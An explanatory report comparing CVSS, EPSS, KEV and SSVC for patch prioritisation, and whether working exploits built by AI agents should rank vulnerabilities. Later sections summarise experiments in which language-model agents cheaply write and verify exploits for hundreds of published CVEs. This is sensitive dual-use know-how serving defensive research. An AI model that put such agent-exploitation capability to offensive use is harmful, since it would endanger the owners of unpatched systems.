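# Using working exploits built by AI agents to decide which vulnerabilities to patch first

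## How organisations decide which vulnerabilities to patch first

Vulnerability prioritisation means deciding the order in which to fix known vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to break a piece of software's security. Most large organisations know of far more vulnerabilities than their staff can fix, so they rank them. They usually rank them by a severity score, and many also use forecasts of which flaws will be attacked or a government list of flaws that attackers have already used.

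AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps, runs commands and reacts to the results, can now provide another kind of evidence cheaply. For many published vulnerabilities, an agent can write an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the flaw to do something the attacker wants. It can then test the exploit on a copy of the software, for a few dollars in total. Some people propose first patching the flaws that agents have exploited in this way. Whether that is a good idea depends on what the present rankings measure and how far they already take exploits into account.

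### From disclosure to patch

CVE-2025-32433 is a flaw in the SSH server of Erlang/OTP, a programming platform. Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to machines remotely, and this flaw lets anyone who can reach the server run code on it without logging in. Its identifier comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the non-profit MITRE runs with sponsorship from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). When somebody reports a flaw, a CVE Numbering Authority assigns the identifier. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a numbering authority can be a software vendor, an open-source project or a research group, among others. A published record needs only the identifier, a prose description and one public reference, so a CVE number shows that somebody has disclosed a flaw but gives little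 indication of how much it matters.

For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplied most of the missing information through its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which aimed to "enrich" every CVE with a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE in April 2026 because its staff could not keep up. NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. It now gives priority to CVEs that meet certain criteria and lists the others without scheduling any work on them. It aims to enrich flaws that attackers are known to have used within one business day, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the numbering authority has already given one, so the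 score a security team sees now often comes from whoever registered the flaw, which may be the company that wrote the faulty software.

A scanner then compares the software on an organisation's machines with the lists of affected products and reports each match as a finding. One CVE on three hundred servers produces three hundred findings. The security team sorts the findings into a patch queue, an ordered list of fixes to apply, and the dispute about exploit proofs is about this sorting. Administrators then work through the queue, testing each fix, arranging downtime and installing it.

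### What a CVSS score rates

The severity score is nearly always a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score. FIRST, a non-profit association of incident response teams, maintains CVSS and released version 4.0 in November 2023. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) divides the metrics into groups, and the Base group mostly determines the score. For this group, an analyst records whether an attacker can work over a network or needs physical access to the machine, whether the attacker must get past built-in defences, whether the attack requires an account or action by another user, and how much damage it does to the system and to others connected with it. A formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical".

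The analyst scores a vulnerability for a reasonable worst case. If the attack works only in a certain configuration, the analyst assumes that the system is in it, and also that the attacker knows the target well. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that when a vendor withholds all details of a flaw, NVD staff assume the worst on every metric, which gives the flaw a 10.0. Worst-case assumptions can produce scores that are far too high. In August 2023 the NVD gave 9.8 to an arithmetic bug in old versions of curl, a common data-transfer tool, though curl's developers had fixed it nearly four years earlier. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, objected that the bug was not a security problem, and the next month the NVD cut the score to 3.3.

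The CVSS base score was not designed to set a patching order, and NIST states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." FIRST expects organisations to adjust the base score with Threat metrics, which reflect the current state of attacks and exploit code, and Environmental metrics, which reflect where the software runs and what defences protect it. To prevent confusion, it prescribes labels for the different scores, from CVSS-B for a base score alone to CVSS-BTE for one with both adjustments. The adjustments can be large. In *Worked Examples*, the security practitioner anpa1200 computed a base score of 10.0 for the Erlang flaw, then 5.9 for the same flaw in one particular environment, which moved it from emergency to scheduled patching. This is one person's calculation, but it follows the procedure FIRST recommends.

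Many organisations skip this step because the base score comes ready-made, while the other metrics need facts that only the organisation has. A common rule is to fix everything scored 7.0 or above. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, which builds a rival ranking, points out that this rule can cover more than half of all published CVEs. The rule therefore does little to help organisations decide which vulnerabilities to patch first.

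### A forecast, a list and a decision tree

That rival ranking is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates each day the chance that attackers will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. According to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, the modellers train a model on the relationship between information about vulnerabilities and separate evidence of daily attack activity, measure its performance and tune it. Then they feed it fresh information every day. A community of nearly 200 practitioners and researchers shaped version 3, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). Version 5, from June 2026, scores more than 318,000 CVEs and, by its makers' measure, ranks them better than version 4 did.

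CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, explains to its security staff that an EPSS score estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a vulnerability somewhere on the internet. The score is therefore the same for a hospital whose vulnerable server faces the public and for one that keeps it in a locked test lab. It also leaves out how much an attack would harm the victim, and FIRST's *What is EPSS?* warns readers never to treat it as a risk score.

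CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that have a CVE number, reliable evidence of past exploitation in the wild, and a clear action to take, such as installing an update. CISA counts a flaw as exploited if someone has run malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Failed attempts also count, as do attacks on honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract intruders), but scanning and security research don't. CISA urges every organisation to prioritise KEV entries, and federal agencies must follow patching rules that CISA (2026) rewrote in June.

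Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) does away with the number altogether. It comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, and its output is an action. In the version that CISA (2022) published as a guide for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, an analyst settles four points:

- whether there is public exploit code or evidence of attacks;
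- whether attackers could reliably automate the attack;
- whether it gives them partial or total control of the software;
- how much essential services and public well-being depend on that software (low, medium or high).

A decision tree then leads to Track, Track* (watch more closely), Attend or Act. Track and Track* both mean patching on the normal schedule, Attend means sooner, and Act means as soon as possible.

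The Erlang flaw lets attackers run code without logging in, which the tree normally counts as automatable. If the flaw also gives total control and has a medium rating for essential services and well-being, the outcome is Track when there is no exploit evidence, Track* once someone publishes exploit code, and Act once there are credible reports of attacks. CERT/CC has a separate tree for organisations that run software, which also considers how exposed the system is to the internet. Its outcomes range from "defer" to "immediate", which may involve halting normal operations.

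### Severity, exploitability, exploitation and risk

People often use these words interchangeably, and specialists sometimes do too. CERT/CC's *Gathering Information About Exploitation* describes EPSS as an estimate of the likelihood of a public proof of concept (published exploit code). But FIRST, which runs EPSS, defines it as the likelihood of observed attacks, which are much rarer than published exploit code.

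Severity is how much harm a successful attack could do. CVSS also includes a judgement of how hard the attack would be, but analysts base that judgement on a description of the flaw and don't have to attempt the attack.

Here, exploitability means whether an attacker can take advantage of a flaw, which may depend on the program's version and configuration. Sources also use this term differently. CISA uses "exploitable" for how *easily* someone can take advantage of a flaw, and CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes exploitability as how likely it is that an exploit will exist.

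Exploitation in the wild means that real attackers have used the flaw. Whether they do depends on the flaw, their goals, their tools and whether they have an easier way in. Many exploitable flaws may never interest attackers. CERT/CC also warns that analysts cannot detect or know about every attack, so records of attacks are incomplete.

The risk a vulnerability poses to an organisation depends on facts that no public database holds. CERT/CC gives the example of a developer whose product uses a library with a vulnerability but never calls the vulnerable part. The developer can reasonably leave the flaw for later, even if it is severe and attackers are exploiting it elsewhere.

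### What an exploitability proof adds

An exploitability proof is a working exploit that a person or AI agent has run against a test copy of the software, with a check that it had the intended effect. The verifier may be a program, another model or a person. The check matters as much as the exploit code because a careless verifier will pass exploits that failed.

Published exploit code is a weaker kind of evidence, although people call it a "proof of concept". CISA defines a proof of concept as code that would allow exploitation when executed, but code on a public website may not meet that definition. It may target another version or only crash the program, and some of it doesn't work at all. Until somebody runs the code, it shows only that someone thought the flaw was worth writing code for. Its existence is still useful to know about because attackers can repair the code and use it, but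 it does not settle whether the flaw is exploitable.

A working exploit proves that a vulnerability can be exploited in the copy tested. It doesn't show whether attackers will try to exploit it, and it shows little about servers that are configured differently.

### Where existing schemes already take exploit evidence

CVSS accounts for exploits through Exploit Maturity, a metric in its Threat group. FIRST defines three values besides the default. "Attacked" applies where attacks have been reported or tools exist that make attacking simpler. "Proof-of-Concept" applies where exploit code is public but there is no sign of attacks or such tools, and "Unreported" applies where there is no sign of any of these. The default is for organisations with no reliable information, and it is scored the same as "Attacked". Exploit evidence can therefore never raise a score above its starting point. Good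 information can lower the scores of flaws that nobody is attacking, and a working exploit could at most stop a score from falling.

This metric doesn't clearly cover exploits that an organisation builds and keeps to itself. FIRST counts attack tools as grounds for "Attacked" even when they are only privately available. On one reading, then, a flaw would count as "Attacked" once a company's agent had built an exploit for it, even if no attacker had targeted the flaw. But the same flaw would also qualify as "Unreported", because the criteria for that value cover only public code, public tools and reported attacks. Older versions of CVSS had a value called "Functional" for exploits that worked in most situations. Version 4.0 dropped it, so whether the code works no longer affects the rating.

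In SSVC, a working exploit would bear on the exploitation question, which has the answers None, Public PoC and Active. Public PoC requires that code exists in a well-known collection such as Metasploit or ExploitDB, or that the vulnerability has a well-known method of exploitation. CERT/CC suggests about three dozen types of weakness, including SQL injection, that could qualify by type alone. A flaw can therefore count as Public PoC even if nobody has written an exploit for it, and a tested exploit kept on a company's private server does not move a flaw from None. An organisation could get round this by defining its own decision point, which CERT/CC encourages, though it asks users not to alter the existing ones.

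If a proof did count as Public PoC, the effect would depend on the other three decision points in CISA's tree. These combine in twelve ways, with the following outcomes.

| State of exploitation | Track | Track* | Attend | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Public PoC | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Active | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Public exploit code makes patching slightly more urgent in this tree, and evidence of real attacks makes it much more urgent. Two combinations call for a faster schedule than normal when the value is None, three when it is Public PoC, and nine when there is evidence of real attacks. These counts are not shares of real vulnerabilities, because some combinations are more common than others.

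EPSS uses published exploit code as one of many inputs to its forecast, and Empirical Security finds and sorts that code with a classifier. Unpublished exploits don't reach the model. Published ones might, but the model was trained on data from a period when writing an exploit took a person some effort. If agents produce exploit code in large amounts, its publication could become a weaker predictor of exploitation.

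A working exploit built by an AI agent does not by itself qualify a vulnerability for CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. CISA states that exploitability is not a criterion for inclusion and that a proof of concept does not count as exploitation.

None of these schemes treats a tested exploit as a category of its own, whereas the proposal to rank by proofs would put flaws that have one first. The basic question is whether fixing proven flaws first would stop more attacks than today's rankings do, if every exploitable flaw could be proved cheaply. Suppose a team has 1,000 vulnerabilities in its queue and time to fix 100 of them before attackers target 20 of the 1,000. If agents prove 60 exploitable and most of the 20 are among those, the team should clearly start there. If agents prove 600, the team still has to choose 100 of the 600 by some other means.

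## What records of real attacks show about severity scores and exploitation forecasts

Working exploits would help most where today's rankings fail to predict which flaws attackers will use. Researchers test a ranking by taking the scores that CVEs had on a given day and checking which of those flaws attackers used afterwards. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count as an attack.

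### What counts as an exploited flaw

EPSS relies on the broadest count. Its makers gather reports from organisations that run intrusion detectors and honeypots around the world, such as Fortinet and the Shadowserver Foundation. They count any recorded attempt, even if it failed or hit a machine without the flaw. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* reports that, by this standard, attackers tried to exploit 12,243 CVEs between July 2016 and December 2022, 6.4% of all those published. For version 4, in March 2025, the makers added malware activity and detections on individual computers. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that they now record attempts against about 12,000 CVEs a month. Empirical trains and runs the EPSS model and sells support for it, so it has an interest in the results it publishes.

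Far fewer vulnerabilities have confirmed attacks. In *The Vulnpocalypse Report*, Grossman identified 3,769 CVEs that attackers had exploited between January 2018 and mid-July 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which sells exploitation data, added 495 CVEs to its own list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495, and CISA had put only 12 of those 61 in its KEV catalog.

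All of these counts miss attacks. The detectors behind EPSS mostly match network traffic against known patterns, so an attack goes unrecorded if nobody has written a pattern for it. They also tend to sit where an organisation's network meets the internet, so they are better at recording remote attacks than attacks on medical devices, factory equipment or a computer the intruder is already using. The counts can also be too high, because the detectors cannot distinguish security researchers' activity from criminals'. The EPSS researchers believe that little of the recorded activity is research, but they have no reliable way to measure how much.

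### Coverage and efficiency

Two ratios describe how well a patching rule performs against such a record:

Coverage = selected flaws that attackers exploited ÷ all flaws that attackers exploited

Efficiency = selected flaws that attackers exploited ÷ all selected flaws

Machine-learning researchers call coverage recall and efficiency precision. A rule that selects every flaw has perfect coverage but very low efficiency. Selecting only one heavily attacked flaw gives perfect efficiency but almost no coverage. A third measure, effort, is the share of all published CVEs that the rule selects.

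Empirical published these figures for the rule "fix everything with CVSS 7.0 or more" when it released EPSS version 4. It applied the rule to about 239,000 CVEs and counted a CVE as exploited if attempts were recorded in the following 30 days. It then set an EPSS cut-off that would catch roughly as many exploited CVEs as the rule did. The numbers of CVEs below are calculated from its rounded percentages.

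| | CVSS 7.0 or more | EPSS version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 50.7% | 6% |
| CVEs selected | about 121,000 | about 14,300 |
| Selected CVEs that attackers tried to exploit | about 6,700 | about 6,700 |
| Efficiency | about 6% | 47% |
| Coverage | 74.6% | roughly the same |

Both rules leave about a quarter of the exploited flaws unfixed, but the EPSS rule takes much less work. Out of every hundred fixes, about 47 under the EPSS rule deal with a flaw that somebody tried to exploit within the month, compared with about six under the CVSS rule. These figures are averages over all published software, and an organisation's own queue may look quite different.

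### How EPSS is trained

EPSS is a statistical model made of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it. For version 3, the researchers described every CVE by 1,477 features, including its age, vendor, CVSS metrics, the words in its description, and whether exploit code was public. They marked the days on which their data partners reported attempts to exploit each CVE, and the model learned which features tended to come before such attempts. The researchers trained the final model on a year of data ending in October 2022, used it to score CVEs as of 1 December, and compared the scores with the attempts recorded over the next 30 days.

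They graded each ranking by plotting efficiency against coverage as the list of selected flaws grew longer and measuring the area under the line. A ranking that put every exploited flaw above all the others would score 1. EPSS version 3 scored 0.779, version 2 0.429, and the CVSS base score 0.051.

Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical changed how it optimises the model, adjusted the scores to match observed attack rates more closely, and improved its classifier for published exploit code. On data from 4 May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, a gain of 23%. Guessing would score about 0.025, which is roughly the share of CVEs that come under attack in a month. Version 3 scored 0.779, but its score isn't directly comparable with the later ones because Empirical measured those on different data that included more kinds of attack.

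All these tests evaluate EPSS on the same kind of detection records it was trained on. If attackers use a flaw but detectors miss it, a low EPSS score counts as a correct prediction. The tests also include flaws that attackers have been using for years. Of the 12,243 CVEs with recorded attempts over six and a half years, almost 8,000 had attempts in December 2022 alone, so most of that month's targets were almost certainly old ones. It is much easier to predict that attackers will keep using a flaw than to predict which new one they will start using.

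### A test on new flaws

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a harder test in *Ties at the Top*. They took the CVEs published between mid-March and December 2025, reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores each had 30 days after publication, and removed any that CISA had already added to the KEV catalog. They then used each score to select 5% of the remaining 38,368 CVEs, or 1,919. Over the following 180 days, CISA added 40 of the 38,368 to the catalog. The EPSS selection included 16 of those 40, and the CVSS selection included 5.

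EPSS did much better, but its efficiency was only 0.83%, or one flaw in 120, compared with 47% in Empirical's test. The two figures measure different things, because CISA lists far fewer flaws than the detectors record, and Martinuz and Ceravolo left out those it had already listed. Their figure is closer to what a team faces when predicting which new flaws will be exploited, though a flaw missing from CISA's catalog may still have been exploited.

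The CVSS selection was also partly arbitrary, because 3,743 flaws tied at exactly 9.8 and only 1,678 of them fit in its 1,919 places. The researchers chose among them by publication date. Other choices would have caught between 3 and 9 of the 40, so EPSS caught more however the ties were broken. A team that ranks by CVSS needs other information to separate thousands of flaws with the same score, and a tested exploit could provide it.

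EPSS did not keep its lead in the next sample, which covered January to March 2026. The CVSS selection included 4 of the 11 flaws that CISA later added to KEV, and the EPSS selection included 3. A different choice among flaws with tied CVSS scores could have put the CVSS count anywhere from 1 to 5. Eleven cases are too few to show which method is better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later added to KEV were in neither selection.

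The study also shows that many listings come too early for a score taken at day 30 to help. CISA had listed 92 of the 2025 flaws by then, more than twice as many as it added over the following 180 days. When the researchers moved the decision to day 7, there were still 60 listings to come, of which EPSS caught 23 and CVSS caught 14. Both samples used EPSS version 4, so they don't show whether version 5 does better on new flaws.

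### Low scores for flaws already in use

Critics of EPSS most often point to the scores that flaws had just before CISA added them to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, examined 250 CVEs added between March 2023 and July 2024. Just before listing, more than two thirds scored below 0.36, the cut-off that gave EPSS version 3 its best balance of coverage and efficiency. Among the 90 with a CVSS score of at least 9.0, nearly all of those from 2022 or earlier had high EPSS scores before listing, while 42 of the 57 newer ones had consistently low scores. Parla concluded that EPSS mostly trails exploitation instead of predicting it.

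*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across all 1,226 CVEs then in the catalog. Only 19.9% had ever reached an EPSS score of 0.5 before listing, and 22.4% had no score. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on agents that build exploits, cites an analysis by Gordeychik that confirms the pattern.

Defenders of EPSS reply that CISA's staff add a flaw to the KEV catalog once, whereas EPSS keeps tracking current activity. Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* reports that just under a hundred KEV entries had recorded exploitation attempts in the past but none in September 2023. It also reports that KEV entries with low scores are more likely to require local access or existing privileges, or to have no published exploit code.

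This reply explains low scores for flaws that attackers have dropped, but it explains low scores for new flaws less well. A better defence is that 0.5 and 0.36 are very high thresholds, and few flaws ever reach 0.5. A team that can make only a fixed number of fixes cares whether a flaw ranks near the top. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, CVE-2025-68613 had an EPSS score of only 0.035 a week after publication, which still put it in the top 5%. CISA listed it three months after publication. Some scores may also be missing because Koscinski and colleagues checked them once a month, so a flaw that appeared and entered the catalog between two checks would show up as having none.

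Even so, Martinuz and Ceravolo's test needs no cut-off score, and EPSS missed 24 of the 40 flaws. It is fair to criticize EPSS for missing most new targets, though it picks them out better than severity scores do.

### Disagreement between scoring systems

Koscinski and colleagues also compared four systems on the same 600 vulnerabilities, which Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, CISA's version of SSVC and the Exploitability Index, a research model that estimates the likelihood of exploitation from the text of a flaw's description and its product's record. The researchers sorted each system's scores into bands and found that no two systems agreed on a flaw's band more often than expected by chance. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems.

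Part of this mismatch comes from how the researchers compared the scores. EPSS put only four of the flaws in its top three occupied bands, while CVSS put more than half in its own top three, so the bands could hardly have matched. When the researchers compared how the two systems ranked the flaws instead, they found a weak to moderate correlation. The systems also measure different things, as the researchers note.

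The disagreement causes practical problems when a team treats the scores as competing measurements of the same thing. Averaging them would not help, and Koscinski and colleagues advise against it. The 13 flaws in their sample that were in the KEV catalog show the weakness of each score. CVSS rated 12 of them at 7.0 or above, but it also rated more than half of the whole sample that high. EPSS rated nine of the 13 below 0.1 and one above 0.7, and had not yet scored the other three.

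### Attacks that nobody detects

The third criticism is that EPSS can learn only from attacks that someone detects. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) argues that this biases EPSS scores towards CVEs that often appear in detected activity. Parla gives the example of CVE-2024-21762, a flaw in Fortinet's firewall software. The flaw had an EPSS score near zero for its first six months, although CISA had listed it as exploited and Fortinet supplies attack data to EPSS. Parla suspects a gap in the training data but could not confirm it because the data are private.

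EPSS's developers reply that their partners run hundreds of thousands of detectors across many industries and countries, so the data plausibly represent mass exploitation. Version 4's wider sources should also help. But an intruder who quietly uses a flaw against a few valuable victims leaves little for the detectors to find. In the December 2022 test, detectors recorded attempts against only 53.2% of KEV entries. Attackers may have stopped using the rest, or the detectors may have missed them, and the data don't show which.

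An agent can show that a flaw is exploitable without relying on attack detectors and before anybody has attacked it. This is an advantage over EPSS for flaws that only a few careful attackers would use. Whether it helps in practice depends on how well the existence of an exploit predicts an attack.

### Exploit code as a warning sign

In 2014 Allodi and Massacci tested patching policies based on CVSS by comparing exploited flaws with similar unexploited ones. Their study is one of several that the EPSS researchers cite for the poor record of severity scores. In 2020 Jacobs and colleagues compared patching strategies by coverage and efficiency and found that attackers exploit only about 5% of known vulnerabilities. In 2022 Suciu and colleagues pointed out that if detectors cover some types of flaw better than others, a model may overestimate how likely attackers are to exploit those types.

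The version 3 paper tested a rule of patching every flaw with a module in Metasploit, a toolkit for testing defences that contains ready-made exploits. The rule had an efficiency of 60.5%, compared with 53.2% for patching everything in the KEV catalog and about 4% for choosing CVEs at random. The Metasploit rule's coverage was only 14.9%, so about 85% of the flaws under attack that month had no Metasploit module.

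Metasploit modules are the closest thing in the older data to exploitability proofs, so the result appears to support patching proven flaws first. It may not carry over to exploits built by AI agents, for two reasons. The less important one is that security testers also use Metasploit, and the detectors count their activity along with that of criminals. The more important one is that, until recently, an exploit existed only if someone thought the flaw was worth days of work, often because attackers were already interested in it. An agent that tries every flaw in the queue doesn't select flaws this way, so its proofs would be more accurate evidence of whether a flaw can be exploited but much weaker evidence of whether anyone wants to exploit it.

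EPSS has also long relied on exploit code. Log4Shell is a flaw in a logging library that attackers used on a huge scale in December 2021. Parla reports that its score, under the EPSS version then in use, fell by more than 30 points when somebody withdrew its Metasploit module, and recovered about 25 days later when the module returned. The flaw had not changed in between, and public exploit code was still spreading on GitHub.

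AI-written code is making public exploit code a noisier signal. VulnCheck (2026) found more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs numbered in 2025, 16.5% more coverage than a year earlier. It attributed much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of it misleading or nonfunctional. Over the same year, it added about 420 CVEs numbered in 2025 to its list of exploited flaws. Even if all of them had public exploit code, patching all 10,480 would have had an efficiency of only about 4%. Later attacks will raise that figure, and VulnCheck's list is much narrower than the detector data behind the Metasploit result. But public code alone is now a weak guide to which flaw to fix first. About a third of the 2025 CVEs used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

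Empirical responded in version 5 of EPSS with a better classifier for exploit code. *FORGE* points out that EPSS still doesn't check whether the code works, except through information from its data partners. Running the code would help by removing the fakes, but it would leave many working exploits for flaws that no attacker has targeted.

### Exploitation in 2026

Exploitation has grown more slowly than disclosure. In Garrity's figures for VulnCheck, the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was 10% higher than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs rose 45%. The 495 newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Many of the 495 were older flaws, so the 1.4% is not the share of new CVEs that were exploited. The number exploited within 31 days of publication was roughly 200, about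 the same as in 2024 and 2025.

Google found a sharper rise using a different count. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026 and counts only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the same period (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Google recorded 141 such flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Over those eight months, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740, and attackers exploited only 0.23% of the year's new flaws, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

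Most of Google's increase came from n-days, flaws that vendors have already disclosed and patched. The group recorded about 8 zero-days (flaws that attackers used before the vendor knew of them) a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026. If its totals include zero-days, n-days rose from fewer than three a month to between six and seven. Patching can prevent n-day attacks but not zero-day attacks, so the order of patching matters more when attackers exploit n-days faster. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published exploit code.

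The two companies also looked at flaws that AI had discovered. Of 1,061 such flaws in VulnCheck's data, attackers exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the 1.4% for all flaws. Google judged that half of the AI-discovered flaws let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others, and thinks the difference largely reflects where research programmes point their agents. The two companies' findings are compatible, since a serious flaw need not attract attackers. Some AI-discovered flaws do attract them quickly. After an agent from Hacktron AI found CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust's remote access software, one group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week.

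In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. The detailed counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) show how wide the range is:

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws, first half of 2026 |
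|---|---|
| Before or on the day of publication | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 |
| More than a year after | 148 |

Nobody could have ranked the first group in time using severity scores, exploitation forecasts or working exploits. But for 304 of the 495 flaws, the first evidence of an attack came more than a month after the flaw was made public, and for nearly half of those 304 it came more than a year after. A team that had picked out those 304 flaws would usually have had time to fix them.

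Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, cites a mean "time to exploit" of minus seven days from the security firm Mandiant, and interprets it as showing that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists. But a few zero-days that attackers used long before the patch can pull the mean below zero even if most attacks come later. Mandiant also measures from the patch, whereas VulnCheck measures from the CVE's publication. The figure therefore does not contradict the 80-day median, and it is a poor guide to how long a team has to fix a typical published flaw.

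### Language models as forecasters

A language model could also estimate the chance of an attack by reading about a flaw, without building an exploit. Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* tested this on 50,000 CVEs, giving GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 the public record for each and asking for the probability of exploitation in the next 30 days. A team able to fix 10% of all CVEs would have covered about 20% of exploited flaws using GPT-4o mini's or Claude 3.7's estimates, and about 35% using Gemini's. With EPSS the team would have covered 80%, and with Empirical's own commercial model 95%.

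The models also tended to give many flaws the same few scores, which left large groups tied. EPSS scores are free, while scoring the sample with the models cost $2,400. Empirical estimated that scoring 250,000 CVEs every hour would cost $288,000 a day.

Empirical had a stake in this result, and the models it tested are far behind those of late 2026. The comparison was also uneven, because EPSS was trained on years of attack data while the language models were given only a public description of each flaw. A stronger model might close some of the gap, but a CVE record seldom contains the facts that determine whether attackers will use a flaw, such as how many organisations run the software and what criminals can gain by attacking it.

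## Experiments in which AI agents build working exploits

An agent that builds an exploit can run it against a copy of the software to see whether it works, rather than guessing from the flaw's description. According to *FORGE*, Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 agents the descriptions of 15 published flaws in 2024, and the agents exploited 13 of them (87%). Even if the 15 flaws had been chosen at random, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. On CVE-Bench, a later collection of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best agents its makers tested exploited only 13% of the flaws when given the descriptions.

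Researchers have since run agents on hundreds or thousands of flaws at a time. The best success rates in these experiments range from 17% to 72%, and much of that difference comes from which flaws the researchers chose and what they counted as success.

### Packages and web applications

The cheapest exploits so far attack small JavaScript packages. In *PoCGen*, Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel (2025) tested a system on 560 known flaws in packages from npm, the main registry of JavaScript code. The flaws were of five types, including command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine. The system had to write a short program that triggered the flaw, and a checker for each type then tested whether the attack had worked, for example by checking whether a particular command had run. The system succeeded on 395 of the 560 flaws (71%) at an average cost of $0.02. The best earlier tool,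 which used no language model, had succeeded on 182. On 126 more recent flaws, the system succeeded 76 times (60%).

These programs often call the vulnerable function directly. An application that uses the package may never pass an attacker's input to that function, so this kind of proof is more useful to the package's developers than to a company deciding what to patch. GitHub's advisory database now includes five of the exploits.

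Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, tested a broader set of 841 CVEs, all published between June 2024 and May 2025 and with public source code. Their system, CVE-GENIE, had to set up the vulnerable version of the software, exploit it, and write a script that confirmed the result. With up to three tries per CVE, it succeeded on 428 (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. It did much better on libraries (73%) than on web applications (45%) or desktop programs (18%).

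More than half of the 428 vulnerabilities had no published exploit in their advisories, so the agents did more than rerun other people's code. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which security experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or about ten hours each. Those flaws were probably harder to reproduce than most of the 841, but the agents still cost far less.

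Shaikh, who works at the software company Dynatrace, drew 603 flaws from the same 841 for *FORGE*, leaving out memory flaws in C and C++ code. One agent writes a small web application that uses the vulnerable package, instead of rebuilding the original software. Another agent attacks the application, and a separate model judges how far the attack got.

| Outcome | Evidence required | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
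| No test application | | 179 |
| Level 0 | No sign of exploitation | 15 |
| Level 1, triggered | The attack sets off the vulnerable function | 81 |
| Level 2, exploited | Serious effects, such as stolen data or access to arbitrary files | 295 |
| Level 3, compromised | Full compromise, such as running commands and seeing their output | 33 |

The headline rate of 67.8% counts the 409 flaws at level 1 or above. Counting only level 2 and above gives 54%. The average cost was $1.50 per CVE attempted, or about $2.20 per success at level 1 or above.

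Agents did worse when the flaws were harder and they had less information. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the 40 web flaws in CVE-Bench. They gave the agents each application's source code, the type of weakness and its suspected location, but no advisory. The agents exploited 12 flaws (30%), and the benchmark's automated tests confirmed each success by checking for effects such as unauthorised database changes. Agents without the source code or location exploited 10%, and ZAP, a conventional web scanner, identified none. AXE ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so its 30% is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

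The largest of these samples comes from Quantro Security, which sells automated vulnerability management. The company announced in July 2026 that its agents had built verified exploits for 2,183 of 3,029 published CVEs (72%). Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* (2026) gives a median cost of $2.83 and a median time of 11 minutes. Callahan's *The $3 Exploit* (2026), a secondary account on the news site Forkast, reports that the sample leans towards open-source software that runs easily in containers (isolated, disposable test environments).

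### Browsers and operating systems

Memory flaws in browsers and operating systems are much harder to exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) assembled 898 memory flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each agent started with an input that triggered the bug and had two hours to turn it into an attack that ran code with privileges it should not have had. The agent proved success by obtaining a "flag", a secret value that only such an attack could read. A judging agent then checked whether the attack had used the intended flaw.

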